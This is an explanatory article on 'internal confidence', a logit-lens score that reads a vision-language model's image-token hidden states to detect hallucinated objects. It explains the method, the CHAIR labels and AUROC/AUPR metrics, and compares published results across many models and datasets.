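# Internal confidence: detecting hallucinated objects from a vision-language model's intermediate layers

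## Object hallucination and how a vision-language model represents an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. Internal confidence is a score for detecting it, introduced by Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. For each object in a caption, they converted the model's internal image vectors at every layer into probabilities over words, then took the highest probability for the object's word across all the vectors and layers. Mentioned objects that are in the image tend to score higher than hallucinated ones. The method needs no second model and no extra training.

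Object hallucination is older than today's vision-language models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that one captioning system described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The woman and the phone are in the photograph, but there is no bench. A second system left the bench out, yet two of the three standard caption metrics, which compare a caption's wording with captions written by people, scored the caption with the bench higher.

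Rohrbach and colleagues examined two likely causes of hallucination, misreading the image and following learned habits about which words go together. In one example, a caption mentioned a fork beside a plate of broccoli, but the image had no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A model that predicted the next word from only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Across the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's predictions. Internal confidence has the best chance of catching errors that come from word habits, because an object added this way should leave little trace in the vectors that represent the image. Errors made by the image-processing part are harder to catch.

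Larger and newer models still hallucinate objects. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem as an obstacle to reliable deployment and gives medical imaging as the example of where it could do harm.

### From pixels to image tokens

Jiang and colleagues ran most of their tests on versions of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with about 7 billion parameters each. Both models consist of a vision encoder, a mapping network and a language model. The language model processes a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. The mapping network turns the encoder's output into vectors that can be placed in the same sequence.

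LLaVA-1.5 does this directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from existing parts in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, and an image passes through those parts as follows.

1. The software resizes the image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. That gives 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all.
2. The vision encoder, a 24-layer network from the CLIP family, turns each patch into a vector. CLIP's training consisted of matching images with their captions. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch inside the encoder, so a patch's vector also carries something of its surroundings.
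3. A small two-layer network converts each of the 576 vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors. The results are the image tokens. (The first LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this step.)
4. The 576 image tokens go into the language model, Vicuna-7B, ahead of the text of the prompt. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, and its output is the caption, one token at a time.

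Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the mapping network, on 558,000 image-text pairs, until the language model can reproduce captions from the image tokens. The second also adjusts the language model, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The vision encoder stays fixed in both stages.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the vector for an image patch holds information about the object at that place. They took photographs with one small target object from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday scenes, and kept only those where LLaVA-1.5 recognised the object but stopped recognising it once noise covered it. They then overwrote the image tokens at the object's position and those immediately next to it, about 33 of the 576 tokens, with an average vector. The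 model then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it before, and it wrongly answered 87% of the open questions about the object that it had previously answered correctly. Overwriting 40 random tokens changed 2% of the descriptions and none of the answers. Overwriting only the object's own tokens lowered both figures to 33%. So for small, clearly visible objects, the information is largely local but extends into the neighbouring tokens.

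*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses the image instead, using a module called the Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from all the encoder's patch vectors, and it passes only the resulting query tokens to the language model. InstructBLIP starts from the weights of an earlier model, BLIP-2. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes 32 queries of 768 numbers each, compared with 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers from a typical encoder, or roughly a tenth as many numbers.

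Each LLaVA image token corresponds to a known square of the picture, while an InstructBLIP query token may mix information from anywhere in it. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also takes the instruction text as input, so the same photograph can produce different image tokens under different prompts.

### Hidden states and the logit lens

Inside the language model, each layer takes the vector at every position and adds something to it. With $h_l(x)$ for the vector that layer $l$ puts out at token $x$ (its hidden state), the update is

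$$h_l(x) = h_{l-1}(x) + a_l(x) + f_l(x).$$

Here $a_l$ is the attention term, which brings in information from other positions, and $f_l$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state by its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The product gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In ordinary text generation, these are the probabilities for the next token.

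The logit lens applies the same matrix too early. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for text-only models: take the hidden state from an intermediate layer, multiply it by $W_U$ as if it were the last one, and look at which words come out on top. For an image token $k_i$ the reading at layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, h_l(k_i)\big),$$

a full probability distribution over the vocabulary, for every image token and every layer.

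In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. LLaVA places the image before the question, so the readings at the image tokens depend on the image alone, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. These readings also stay the same while the model writes its caption, so one pass over the image is enough to check every object the caption mentions. In InstructBLIP, the readings also depend on the instruction, because the Q-Former uses it to produce the image tokens.

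It is odd that this works at all. A text model's hidden states drift toward the next word because training penalises wrong predictions at every position. At image positions there is no such penalty. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write out the training loss for the usual set-up:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{caption}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}),$$

where $y_t$ is the caption's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the text before it. The sum runs over the caption's tokens only. The model never has to predict a word at a patch of sky, and whatever it would predict there has no direct effect on the loss.

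Neo and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest an explanation. The language model's layers first learned from text to build up a prediction by adding the directions of likely words. The same weights process the image positions, so they may do the same thing there. Consistent with this, Krojer and colleagues connected three text-trained language models to three vision encoders and trained only the connector. In most of the nine pairings, the logit lens still produced sensible words for many patches in the later layers, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning the language model with images. Patches were also readable from an encoder that had learned from images without any text. The study also found that image tokens, even when they enter the language model, resemble the hidden states of words in context from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. The remaining layers would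 then receive vectors similar to those they process for text.

*Encoded but Unused* decodes patches on a plate in LLaVA into words. The early layers give nothing useful, but from the middle layers on, the top words are "plate", "white" and "round". Neo and colleagues measured how often such decoding gives the correct class word, using 170 COCO images of fairly large objects. At the best layer for each image, the correct word was the most likely one for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. This layer was around the 26th of 33 (the count appears to include the input). The test is strict, since a patch on a sweater that decodes to "diam", for its diamond pattern, counts as a miss. For a small Qwen2-VL model, the figure was 6.5%.

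The logit lens also misses some of what image tokens encode. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words for a patch fitted the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers they examined, at least one word fitted for 24% of patches with the logit lens, compared with 68% with their own method, which compares image tokens with a large store of hidden states from real sentences. Part of the gap comes from the early layers, where $W_U$ is a poor match for the hidden states. Another part arises because $W_U$ is used to predict the *next* token. On a picture containing the printed word "couch", for example, the logit lens returned "potato" for the patch. A low probability for an object's word can therefore mean either that the image token doesn't encode the object or that the lens doesn't reveal it.

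### Labelling objects with CHAIR

Testing a detector requires labels for which mentioned objects are hallucinated. Most of this work uses CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues designed around the 80 object categories of COCO. CHAIR splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and maps synonyms to categories with a fixed list, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats two-word names as units, so a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as real if it appears in either the outlines that annotators drew around objects or the captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone mislabeled too many real objects as hallucinated. COCO's outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table", and people writing captions leave out many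 objects. Combining the sources helps, but the labels still contain errors.

CHAIR then reports two ratios:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Take the bench caption and add two invented ones.

| Caption | COCO objects found | Not in the annotations |
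|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| Two players eating hot dogs at a table with a cup | person, hot dog, dining table, cup | dining table, cup |
| A cat asleep on a bed next to a lamp | cat, bed | none |

There are nine mentions, three of them hallucinated, so CHAIR_I is 3/9, or 33%. Two of the three captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIR_S is 2/3, or 67%. The second caption counts once in CHAIR_S even though it has two errors. The lamp is not counted because COCO has no lamp category, so a hallucinated lamp would not affect either score.

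CHAIR_S also grows with caption length, since a single hallucinated object is enough for a caption to count as hallucinated. Among the 2018 systems, which wrote one-sentence captions, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object. Jiang and colleagues measured 51.1% for LLaVA-1.5, which writes a paragraph, and found that 14.6% of its object mentions were hallucinated. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

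A second benchmark, POPE, uses yes/no questions instead of captions. The questions take the form "Is there a [object] in this image?" and cover both present and absent objects. They are divided into three sets (random, popular and adversarial), for which Liu and colleagues report F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall) of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Measuring a detector

CHAIR is useful for a detector because it labels each mentioned object as real or hallucinated. The detector gives each object a score and classifies it as real if the score is above a threshold and hallucinated if it is below. Two measures summarise performance over all possible thresholds.

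AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores above a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Suppose three real objects score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two hallucinated ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The real object scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50%, whatever the mix of real and hallucinated objects.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With real objects as the positive class, precision is the share of objects above the threshold that are real, and recall is the share of all real objects that are above it. The usual way to compute the area is to average the precisions measured as the threshold drops past each real object. In the example, these are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AUPR is 92%. Jiang and colleagues report this measure as mAP.

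The chance level of AUPR is the share of real objects, which is 60% in the example and often higher in practice. In 5,000 LLaVA-1.5 captions, Jiang and colleagues counted 15,053 distinct real objects and 4,372 hallucinated ones, so random scores on that set would reach an AUPR of about 77%. An AUPR of 80% there would be a weak result, even though an AUROC of 80% would be clearly better than chance. *MetaToken* (2024), another detector with CHAIR labels, treats hallucinated objects as the positive class. Swapping the classes and the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, but it would lower the chance level of AUPR on the LLaVA captions to about 23%.

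## How the internal confidence score is computed

The logit lens gives every word a probability at every image token and every layer. In LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and 32 layers, that makes 18,432 probabilities per word for a single photograph. A detector needs one number per object, and Jiang and colleagues keep the largest. For an object $o$, the internal confidence is

$$c_o = \max_{\substack{1 \le l \le L \\ 1 \le i \le n}} \; \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, h_l(k_i)\big)_o .$$

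Here $n$ is the number of image tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, and the subscript $o$ selects the probability of the object's word. The computation has six steps.

1. Run the image and the prompt through the model, and keep the hidden state of every image token after every layer.
2. Multiply each hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$.
3. Apply the softmax to the resulting logits, separately for each position and layer.
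4. Look up the object's word. If the name consists of several word pieces, take the highest probability among the pieces.
5. Take the highest of these values over all image tokens and all layers. This is $c_o$.
6. Compare $c_o$ with a threshold. An object below it counts as hallucinated.

The scores are useful only when compared with each other or with a threshold. Training does not penalise predictions at image positions, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the object is there.

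### A small example

Suppose an image has three patches (grass, a dog's head and the dog's back) and the language model has three layers. The caption mentions a dog and a bench, but the image has no bench. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Layer | "dog" at grass | "dog" at head | "dog" at back | "bench" at grass | "bench" at head | "bench" at back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
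| 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The internal confidence of "dog" is 0.64, from the head patch at layer 2. For "bench" it is 0.06, from the grass patch at layer 3. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector accepts the dog and flags the bench.

Only the highest of the nine readings for each word affects the result. If the reading for "bench" at the grass patch in layer 2 had been 0.35 and the other readings had stayed the same, the method would have classified the bench as real.

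### The softmax: words share one total

A word's probability at a position depends on its own logit and on the logits of all the other words. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the size of LLaVA-1.5's, and suppose that "dog" has a logit of 12 at some patch while every other word has 0. The probability of "dog" is then

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + 31{,}999} \approx 0.84.$$

If "puppy" has a logit of 13 at the same patch, the probability of "dog" falls to about 0.26, because most of the probability goes to "puppy". The logit of "dog" is still 12, so the evidence for a dog has not weakened. Internal confidence therefore measures how far a word's score exceeds those of the alternatives at its best position, which is not quite the same as how strongly the image token encodes the object.

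The alternatives include words that do not name objects. In LLaVA, the plate patches that decode to "plate", "white" and "round" divide their probability among a noun and two adjectives, all of them correct. Each patch has its own total, so objects in different parts of the picture do not reduce each other's probability in this way, and many objects in one image can have high scores.

One reason to accept this side effect is that raw logits are hard to compare. Their size can differ between layers and between tokens, so a logit of 12 may be unusually high at one layer and ordinary at another. The softmax puts all 18,432 readings on the same scale from 0 to 1, which is necessary for their maximum to be meaningful.

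### The maximum: one reading decides

Taking the maximum over positions suits objects that fill only a small part of the picture. Suppose a cup covers 5 of the 576 patches, and its word has a probability of 0.8 at each of them and zero everywhere else. The average over all patches is 0.007, but the maximum is 0.8. The layer at which a patch is easiest to read differs from image to image, so taking the maximum over layers avoids having to choose one in advance.

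The price is that a single stray reading is enough to make an absent object look real, and the chance of one grows with the number of readings. Suppose that an absent word has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold at any single reading. If the readings were independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ readings passes would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{N}.$$

This is about 0.6% with the 576 readings of one layer and about 17% with all 18,432. Real readings are far from independent, because each layer only adds to the vector from the layer before and neighbouring patches often show the same thing. The true increase is therefore smaller, but it can't be negative, because adding readings to a maximum never lowers it.

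Extra readings can raise the scores of both real and absent objects, but a real object that already scores 0.95 has much less room to rise than an absent one near zero. Beyond some point, more readings probably narrow the gap between the two groups.

The position of the highest reading also matters, because a high score is better evidence if it comes from the object itself. In LLaVA, where each image token has a known place in the picture, patches with high readings for a word tend to lie on the object. Jiang and colleagues tested this by separating objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet images. After LLaVA named the object, they computed a 24 × 24 map of the name's internal confidence at each patch, enlarged it to the size of the image and applied a threshold. This classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, against 67.3% for a map made from LLaVA's attention weights, which record how strongly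 the generated word draws on each image token. A method that uses only the CLIP image encoder reached 75.6%. The test covers only objects that are in the picture, so it gives little evidence about where the highest reading falls for an absent object.

### Present and absent objects

The idea of using $c_o$ as a detector came from comparing objects that are in an image with objects that are not. Jiang and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on 5,000 random images from a COCO validation set and computed the internal confidence of all 80 COCO categories for each image. Only a few categories are present in any one image, so they kept a random subset of the scores for absent ones to make the two groups easier to compare. In both models, present objects tended to score higher.

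This comparison is an easier test than detecting hallucinations, because most of the absent categories are things that no caption of the image would mention, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. A hallucinated object usually fits the scene, and the image may well contain something similar. The comparison shows that the score responds to what is in the image, but the results are weaker for separating real objects from hallucinated ones among those a model mentions.

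Jiang and colleagues also published the scores for objects in individual captions. The table lists some of them, with each scene described as in the model's caption.

| Model | Scene | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Street corner | stop sign 99.27%, truck 2.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Men in uniform around a cake | cake 99.99%, man 96.33%, chair 57.04%, cup 6.85%, TV 0.69% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Man and girl on a horse | horse 96.33%, girl 29.65%, dining table 2.43% |
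| InstructBLIP | Airliner on a runway | airplane 56.59%, plane 19.46%, person 0.53%, fire hydrant 0.23% |
| InstructBLIP | Kitchen sink | sink 97.07%, spoon 5.19%, knife 0.30%, fork 0.07% |

The main subject of a picture often scores above 95%, and many background items score below 7%. The researchers chose these examples, so they illustrate the scale of the score but not its error rate. The airliner example shows the effect of the softmax. "Airplane" and "plane" name the same aircraft in the same image, yet one scores almost three times as high as the other. InstructBLIP's threshold is 20%, so the detector would accept only one of the two names. This error is another of the naming problems that affect real objects.

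### Other ways to combine the readings

The formula involves choosing which layers to read, how to combine positions, and how to handle an object name split into several tokens. Later detectors that use the logit lens have changed all three choices.

Internal confidence is now usually computed from a single layer. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 32, the last. In its tests, later layers worked better and the last worked best, but those tests used the complete detector, which includes other signals, so the last layer may not be best for internal confidence alone. Lai and colleagues also read the image tokens at one late layer, which is 32 for LLaVA-1.5, 30 for InstructBLIP and 35 for the more recent Qwen3-VL. Using a single layer cuts LLaVA's readings from 18,432 to 576, which leaves fewer chances for a stray value, but it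 can miss an object that is readable only at an earlier layer. In the dog example, reading only layer 3 lowers the dog's score from 0.64 to 0.47 and leaves the bench at 0.06.

For positions, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replace the maximum with a sum:

$$M(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(o),$$

where $p_i(o)$ is the probability of the object's word at image token $i$ in the chosen layer. In the dog example this gives 0.70 for "dog" and 0.07 for "bench". A sum uses the evidence from every patch, so one stray reading counts for less when the real objects in the comparison cover many patches. It also has a bias that the maximum lacks, in favour of large objects. A bus with a probability of 0.1 at 200 patches sums to 20, and a cup with 0.8 at 5 patches sums to 4. Small background values add up as well: a word with a probability of 0.001 at all 576 patches reaches 0.58, more than a small object with a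 single reading of 0.5.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues limit these effects by passing the sum through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0.5 and 1. They then use the result to scale a different score. They describe it as a soft check on the other evidence, not as a detector. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects averaged 0.686 after this step and hallucinated objects averaged 0.559.

According to Lai and colleagues, *GLSim* (2025) uses the probabilities only to select the $K$ image tokens where the object's word is most probable. It then computes the score from the similarity between those tokens' hidden states and the hidden state of the word in the caption. Lai and colleagues adopt the same selection step and set $K$ to 32 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 4 for InstructBLIP, which has far fewer image tokens. Averaging over several positions reduces the effect of a single odd reading, but it can dilute the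 signal from a small object. The only direct comparison between a maximum and an average comes from Lai and colleagues' own detector, which applies the logit lens to the prompt's text tokens as well as the image. There the maximum did slightly better than an average over the top few tokens, which they attribute to the noise that less informative tokens add to an average. However, the prompt has few tokens, and the result could differ for hundreds of image patches.

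The third choice is how to score names made of several pieces, such as "hot dog". Jiang and colleagues take the highest probability among the pieces for detection, but the mean for their segmentation test. Under the maximum, "hot dog" would score high wherever "dog" does. They acknowledge more generally that a piece that occurs in many different words adds noise to the score. Both later papers use only the first piece. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared three options on LLaVA-1.5-7B, again for their complete detector. The first piece gave an AUROC of 86.2%, the average over pieces 85.1% and the last piece 79.6%. They did not test the maximum.

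When Lai et al. and Hasanebrahimi et al. use internal confidence as a baseline, they compute it from the first token of each object's name. For names with more than one token, their score differs slightly from the formula's.

### Thresholds

Labelling a single object as real or hallucinated requires a confidence threshold, though computing AUROC and AUPR does not. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 (an open model with 8 billion parameters) and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT (the successor to LLaVA-1.5). The girl on the horse, at 29.65%, counts as real under LLaVA-1.5's threshold but would count as hallucinated under LLaVA-NeXT's.

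The number of readings per word cannot be the main reason the four thresholds differ. More image tokens or layers give absent words more chances of a high value, so a model with more readings should need a higher threshold to exclude the same share of them. But with InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens, a 32-layer language model gives 1,024 readings per word, about an eighteenth of LLaVA-1.5's number, and InstructBLIP's threshold is twice as high.

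Other differences between the models must outweigh the count. Each InstructBLIP token can combine information from the whole picture, which may make it easier for an object's word, or the word for something similar, to reach a high probability. The models also differ in how closely the hidden states at image positions match the rows of $W_U$. A closer match would raise the readings for present and absent objects alike. These effects cannot be calculated from a model's description, so in practice the threshold has to be set for each model using labelled images.

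The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Jiang and colleagues chose theirs for erasing objects and deliberately let some real objects fall below it, because their erasing method seldom removes a real object from the caption. A detector that warns users might need a lower threshold, since every real object below it becomes a false alarm. The threshold can also vary with the type of word, even within one model. For a few InstructBLIP examples with wrong colours and numbers, Jiang and colleagues edited only words that scored below 0.05, a quarter of their threshold for objects.

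Other scores built on the logit lens have the same problem. Lai and colleagues set thresholds on 500 validation samples per model. For *GLSim*, the threshold was 0.093 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.0137 on Qwen3-VL, a sevenfold difference. For their own detector, the thresholds on the same two models were 0.0000094 and 0.00000158. These values are small partly because Lai and colleagues divide the logits by 10 before the softmax when they read the prompt's tokens, which flattens the distribution. In the earlier example with "dog" at a logit of 12 and every other word at 0, this division would lower the probability from 0.84 to about 0.0001. The division changes the probabilities but not the order of the words at any one position, so the absolute size of a score depends as much on how it is computed as on the image.

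Computing internal confidence therefore requires no weight training, but turning the score into a decision still requires labeled examples for each model.

### Computing cost and access

Most of the computation is in the softmax, which requires the logits of all 32,000 vocabulary entries at every position and layer, even if the caption mentions a single object. LLaVA-1.5 has 18,432 combinations of position and layer, so this comes to about 590 million probabilities per image.

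Lai and colleagues timed one such projection, which multiplies the image tokens by $W_U$. It took 38.5 milliseconds on LLaVA-1.5 and 97.6 on Qwen3-VL, about 2% and 0.5% of the time each model took to write its answer (1,870 and 19,550 milliseconds). Their detector reads only one layer, whereas internal confidence reads all 32 in LLaVA-1.5. If the time grew in proportion, the projections would take about 1.2 seconds, roughly two thirds of the time for the answer, though code that processes the layers together might well be faster.

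Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured the peak GPU memory each detector needed on LLaVA-1.5-7B after the model had written its caption. Internal confidence needed 15.77 GB, *GLSim* needed 13.54 GB, and a detector that uses only the output probabilities needed 13.33 GB. The 2.4 GB difference between internal confidence and the output-probability detector is about what 590 million probabilities occupy at four bytes each, so the software probably held all of them at once. A program can avoid this by processing one layer at a time, updating the running maximum for each object, and discarding the rest. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compute their own logit-lens readings in portions like this, and their detector's peak was no higher than that of the output-probability detector.

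Access to the model is a stricter requirement than computing power. The method needs the hidden states at the image positions and the unembedding matrix. Anyone who runs an open model can get both, but a commercial service that returns only text provides neither, so only the developer of a closed model can compute its internal confidence. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares seven detectors and counts internal confidence as one of five "white box" methods, which need a model's internal signals. The other two use only the logits of the words that the model outputs.

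## How accurately the score separates real from hallucinated objects

After the easier comparison of present and absent COCO categories, Jiang and colleagues tested internal confidence on the objects that the models mentioned in their own captions. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 each captioned 5,000 images from COCO's training set.

The baseline was output probability, the probability the model gave to the object's word when writing it. If the name was split into several tokens, the baseline used the highest of their probabilities. Earlier work had found more hallucinations among objects that models were uncertain about, so a low output probability should be a warning sign. There was also a smaller test with LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1. All scores in the table are percentages.

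| Model | Images | AUROC, output probability | AUROC, internal confidence | mAP, output probability | mAP, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5,000 | 55 | 83 | 53 | 78 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5,000 | 47 | 68 | 49 | 60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 500 | 66 | 75 | 93 | 95 |
| Cambrian-1 | 500 | 73 | 83 | 94 | 97 |

Internal confidence did better than the baseline on every model, in both mAP and AUROC. The headline figures are relative improvements in mAP of 47.17% for InstructBLIP and 22.45% for LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP's mAP rose from 53% to 78%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and LLaVA-1.5's rose by 11 points. AUROC rose by 28 points for InstructBLIP and 21 for LLaVA-1.5, from baselines close to the 50% that random scores would reach.

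### An mAP below chance

The mAP values for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP do not fit the paper's own counts, which come from a separate run on 5,000 training images. By those counts, random scores would reach an mAP of about 77% on LLaVA-1.5's captions and about 76% on InstructBLIP's. Internal confidence reached 60% and 78%, so it would be worse than random on LLaVA-1.5 and barely better on InstructBLIP, even though its AUROC is well above 50% on both.

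AUROC and mAP can disagree, but not by this much. An AUROC of 68% means that, on average, 32% of the hallucinated objects score above a given real one. mAP suffers most when hallucinated objects sit at the very top of the ranking. Suppose, then, that 32% of LLaVA-1.5's 4,372 hallucinated objects, about 1,400, score above every real object and the rest score below every real object. This is very close to the worst case. The precision at the $i$-th real object is $i/(i + 1{,}400)$, and the average over all 15,053 real objects is

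$$\frac{1}{15{,}053}\sum_{i=1}^{15{,}053}\frac{i}{i+1{,}400} \approx 0.77.$$

An mAP of 60% is therefore impossible with that mix of objects. The same calculation for InstructBLIP gives a minimum of about 84%, which is also above the reported 78%.

The test set probably had a different mix of real and hallucinated objects. A score that is no better than chance has an mAP near the share of real objects. Both baselines were near chance, with mAPs of 49% and 53%, which suggests roughly equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects. Jiang and colleagues had already thinned out the larger group for the 80-category comparison and may have done the same here, but they do not say so or give the number of objects in the test. On a balanced set, an mAP of 60% would be modest and 78% would be good. AUROC does not depend on the mix, so it is safer to compare with other studies.

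The smaller test has the opposite problem, because LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 hallucinate much less. In the same paper's editing test on 500 images, 6.8% and 3.3% of their object mentions were hallucinated, respectively. With such captions, random scores would reach an mAP of about 93% and 97%. Since the detector's mAP on Cambrian-1 is also 97%, the evidence that it works is its AUROC of 83%.

### Later tests on more models

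Three studies from 2026 recomputed internal confidence on COCO captions. Lai and colleagues sampled 5,000 images three times and averaged the results, while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used 500 validation images. Both groups were presenting their own detectors, so they had no reason to tune internal confidence for its best performance. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* compares existing detectors on 5,000 validation images and does not promote a new one. All three studies score only the first piece of an object's name.

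They include two baselines that use only the model's output. Likelihood is the output probability of the first piece, usually on a logarithmic scale, which does not change the ranking. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at that point in the caption:

$$H = -\sum_{y} q(y)\log q(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $y$ as the next token. High entropy means that many words were in contention, and it counts as a sign of hallucination.

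Each cell below gives the AUROC in percent for likelihood, entropy and internal confidence, in that order.

| Model | Lai and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | *Robustness of Internal Signals* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.2 / 63.3 / 73.5 | 70.3 / 71.4 / 73.9 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 78.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | – / – / 73.7 | 69.1 / 71.0 / 70.3 | 72.2 / 73.6 / 74.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.4 / 67.8 / 81.6 | 65.3 / 65.8 / 84.6 | 81.1 / 82.5 / 88.1 |
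| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | – | 59.0 / 58.3 / 78.0 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | – | 57.6 / 45.8 / 75.8 | – |
| Shikra-7B | – | 66.7 / 69.2 / 68.5 | – |
| InternVL2-8B | – | – | 64.3 / 65.8 / 77.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | – | 64.3 / 64.4 / 66.6 | – |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 66.1 / 57.3 / 65.1 | – | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 64.3 / 65.6 / 71.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 65.5 / 68.1 / 64.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.1 / 66.2 / 67.7 | – | 66.5 / 68.5 / 69.1 |
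| Gemma-4-E4B | – | – | 65.4 / 67.3 / 69.8 |

The AUROC values are similar to or higher than the original ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches 73% to 79%, compared with 68% originally, and InstructBLIP reaches 82% to 88%, compared with 83%. But the advantage over the model's own output is mostly smaller. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, internal confidence beats the better of the two baselines by 2.5 to 8 points, whereas it beat output probability by 21 points in the original test.

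Part of the reason may be that Jiang and colleagues' baseline takes the highest probability among the pieces of an object's name, which favours long names. Once a model has written the first half of "skateboard", the second half is almost certain, whether or not there is a skateboard in the picture. The decoding method also matters. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 70.3% for likelihood on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and returns the most probable one, it fell to 59.4%. Internal confidence stayed between 73.3% and 74.9% under four decoding methods. In LLaVA, the decoding method affects which objects are scored but not their internal confidence.

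In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied why output probability is a weak signal. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden states at the object words in captions of 5,000 COCO images, using 80% of the data. On the rest, the classifier clearly separated real from hallucinated objects, while likelihood did not. The hidden states at these words contained the information, but converting them into word probabilities with the unembedding matrix lost most of it. Internal confidence uses the same matrix at the image positions, so it may lose information in a similar way.

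On newer models, internal confidence has little or no advantage. Entropy beats it by 3.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL, and likelihood beats it by one point on mPLUG-Owl3. On Qwen3-VL, Lai and colleagues found that internal confidence led entropy by 1.5 points, but the two are effectively tied because the standard deviations over three samples were 2.1 points for internal confidence and 1.6 for entropy.

Tests on two other image collections show how far the results depend on COCO. Lai and colleagues used Objects365, which has annotations for 365 categories, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used Pascal VOC, which has annotations for 20.

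| Data set | Model | Likelihood | Entropy | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| Objects365 | InstructBLIP-7B | 61.6 | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Objects365 | mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 55.9 | 50.9 | 64.6 |
| Objects365 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Objects365 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Pascal VOC | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6 | 53.1 | 71.1 |
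| Pascal VOC | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.6 | 62.4 | 77.5 |
| Pascal VOC | InstructBLIP-7B | 60.4 | 60.6 | 83.0 |
| Pascal VOC | MiniGPT-4 | 58.0 | 53.5 | 68.6 |

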